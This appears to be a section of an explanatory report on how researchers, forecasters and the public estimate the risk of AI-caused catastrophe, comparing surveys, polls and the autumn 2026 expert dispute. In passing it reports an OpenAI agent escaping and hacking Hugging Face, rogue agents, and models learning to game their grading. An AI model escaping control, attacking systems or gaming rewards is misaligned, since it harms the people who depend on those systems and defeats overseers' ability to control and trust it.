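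Film robots also came up in focus groups that the research firm Engagious held with American conservatives and liberals in July and August 2026. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that participants mentioned *The Terminator*, *I, Robot* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but only after hearing a script that mentioned Hollywood.

A real event made catastrophe plausible to participants. In the first round, warnings from the heads of AI companies had worked fairly well on liberals and hardly at all on conservatives. In the second, participants heard how an OpenAI agent had escaped and hacked Hugging Face, and many were horrified. The attack involved no robots. The firm was looking for messages that would build support for regulation, so its findings are better evidence of what persuades people than of what they already believed.

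### Estimates from researchers and forecasters

The most quoted expert figure comes from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which asked for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer among 1,321 researchers was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high estimates, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The survey's wording also covers a future in which everyone survives and has enough food but humanity has permanently lost power.

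AI Impacts asked a different group of researchers about the same outcome, but caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. The two medians cannot both be right, because the narrower event is part of the broader one and so cannot be more likely. Naming a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine. A survey that described a famine caused by AI in detail might get a high estimate for the same reason.

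Results also depend on who is asked. An audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave an average answer of 50.5% to a similar question, probably in large part because worried people are more likely to attend.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' complaint that a preoccupation with speculative futures distracts from present harms such as discrimination. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested that idea in 2025 and found that people who read apocalyptic warnings stayed just as alert to present problems. Their finding answers that complaint, but not the doubt about whether the survey's numbers are reliable.

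In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, held a tournament that tried to improve forecasts through debate. Over several months, 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, discussed their predictions. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For AI killing at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Both groups therefore thought a catastrophe of that size was four to six times as likely as extinction, which is consistent with RAND's doubts about AI killing everyone.

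Debate barely narrowed the gap between the superforecasters and the experts, and both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. The superforecasters' median date for an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. These errors are a reason not to treat the 2022 figures as current, though they don't settle which group is right about extinction.

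### From 16% to 73% of Americans

Public polls vary even more than expert estimates. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) and YouGov give results from 2023, and MarketingProfs reports a YouGov poll from late 2024. In early 2026, YouGov asked about technology in general. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, asked registered voters a more direct question.

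| Poll | Date and sample | What people answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* | 2023, 1,099 US adults | Agree that "AI is likely to cause human extinction" | 48% |
| YouGov | 2023, 20,810 US adults | Concerned about AI ending the human race | 46% |
| MarketingProfs | Nov–Dec 2024, 1,110 US adults | Concerned about AI ending the human race | 36% |
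| YouGov | Aug 2025, 1,128 US adult citizens | Robots or AI among the three likeliest causes of extinction | 16% |
| YouGov | Early 2026, US adults | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| Jain | May–June 2026, 3,008 registered US voters | Likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Quinnipiac University | Sept 2026, US adults | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

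Much of the spread in results comes from differences between the questions. People can be concerned about something they think unlikely, and the phrase "could potentially threaten" is easy to agree with. Events matter too, since the Quinnipiac poll followed weeks of news about rogue agents. Concern has also become more political. Between 2023 and September 2026, it rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

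Worry has not made AI a priority for most voters. Jain found that only 6% named it as one of their two top issues.

Android Central describes a YouGov poll of 1,770 adults, conducted for Yahoo in October 2025. Most thought it likely that AI would one day destroy humanity, yet 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, so at least a tenth must have said both. The two beliefs are compatible, because an AI wouldn't have to be smarter than people to damage something they depend on, though some respondents may have answered carelessly.

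### The dispute of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. If that risk were the same every year, it would be at least

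1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1.05% a year.

The superforecasters' 0.38%, spread over the 78 years to 2100, is about 0.005% a year. Hubinger's estimate is more than 200 times as high.

In November, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that they are learning to game the grading. The same month, the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, brought its forecasts forward in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The group now thinks AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI development. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

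These forecasts concern different things. Hubinger's is about deaths, Christiano's is about control and the AI Futures Project's is about ability. Very capable AI might never take over, and a takeover might leave most people alive. None of the headline figures is broken down into separate odds for hunger, disease or armed machines. Axios did report fears of an indirect route in its account of the September warnings, in which rogue systems could attack infrastructure on an unprecedented scale.

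In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, published in October, the science writer Philip Ball objects to the framing of the debate more than to the numbers. He thinks the AI industry has set the terms by promoting a myth that its inventors are geniuses whose work no one else can understand. As a result, he argues, journalists assume that the people who build AI know best and hardly ask where their estimates come from.

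Ball is right that building a language model doesn't make anyone an expert on famine or power grids. His claim that the industry imposed the story is less convincing, because he himself mentions earlier warnings from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom ran an AI company. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google to speak more freely and called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable".

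In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, computer scientist Cal Newport argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, that making language models larger won't be enough, and that people have used the idea of self-improving AI to avoid technical detail since the 1960s. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" and blames the Hugging Face attack on reckless experiments.

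Newport's confidence about the limits of language models looks less justified after a year of very fast progress. One reader pointed out that the best models scored no more than 2% on a reasoning test early in 2026, and that the test was solved by September. The AI Futures Project bases its update mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, and that estimate is evidence against dismissing self-improvement as just a story.

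His argument also leaves indirect routes open, because several of them would begin with cyber mayhem. Another reader complained that nobody explains how an AI without a physical presence would destroy crops. A third answered that if electricity, water and telecommunications failed, food would disappear from shops within weeks and most people would starve within months. That outcome is much worse than in the simulations by Blouin and colleagues, where famine became a danger only when repairs took a year.

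### Forecasts without a track record

A weather forecaster's 10% chance of rain can be checked against hundreds of similar days, but Hubinger's estimate concerns an event that can happen only once. Humanity's survival to 2036 would not show that his estimate was wrong, since he considers survival the most likely outcome, and if humanity dies out, nobody will be left to check it. Forecasters can test their views on nearer events, such as what AI can do next year, but a good record there shows only part of the skill needed, because predicting a famine also requires knowledge of grain stocks, repair crews and governments.

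Well-known estimates often refer to different outcomes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Yoshua Bengio's estimate of a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic" and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". Either could include a disaster that most people survive. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked AI models the AI Impacts question. Their answer probably reflects the human debate they learned from and so adds little independent evidence.

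Estimates like these show that many well-informed people take the danger seriously, and repeating the question over time can show whether they are becoming more worried. But the estimates give little information about how a catastrophe would happen. Suppose two researchers each put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. One assigns nine percentage points to engineered disease and one to hunger, and the other does the reverse. A government that knew only the totals could not tell whether to spend its money on vaccines or granaries.

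Vermeer writes in Scientific American that RAND's team doubted that such numbers were useful for policy. By studying particular methods of causing catastrophe, the team arrived at specific advice, such as restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, that it could not have drawn from an overall percentage. Pollsters could make their figures more useful by asking people to divide their estimate among causes of death, with hunger and armed machines as separate answers.
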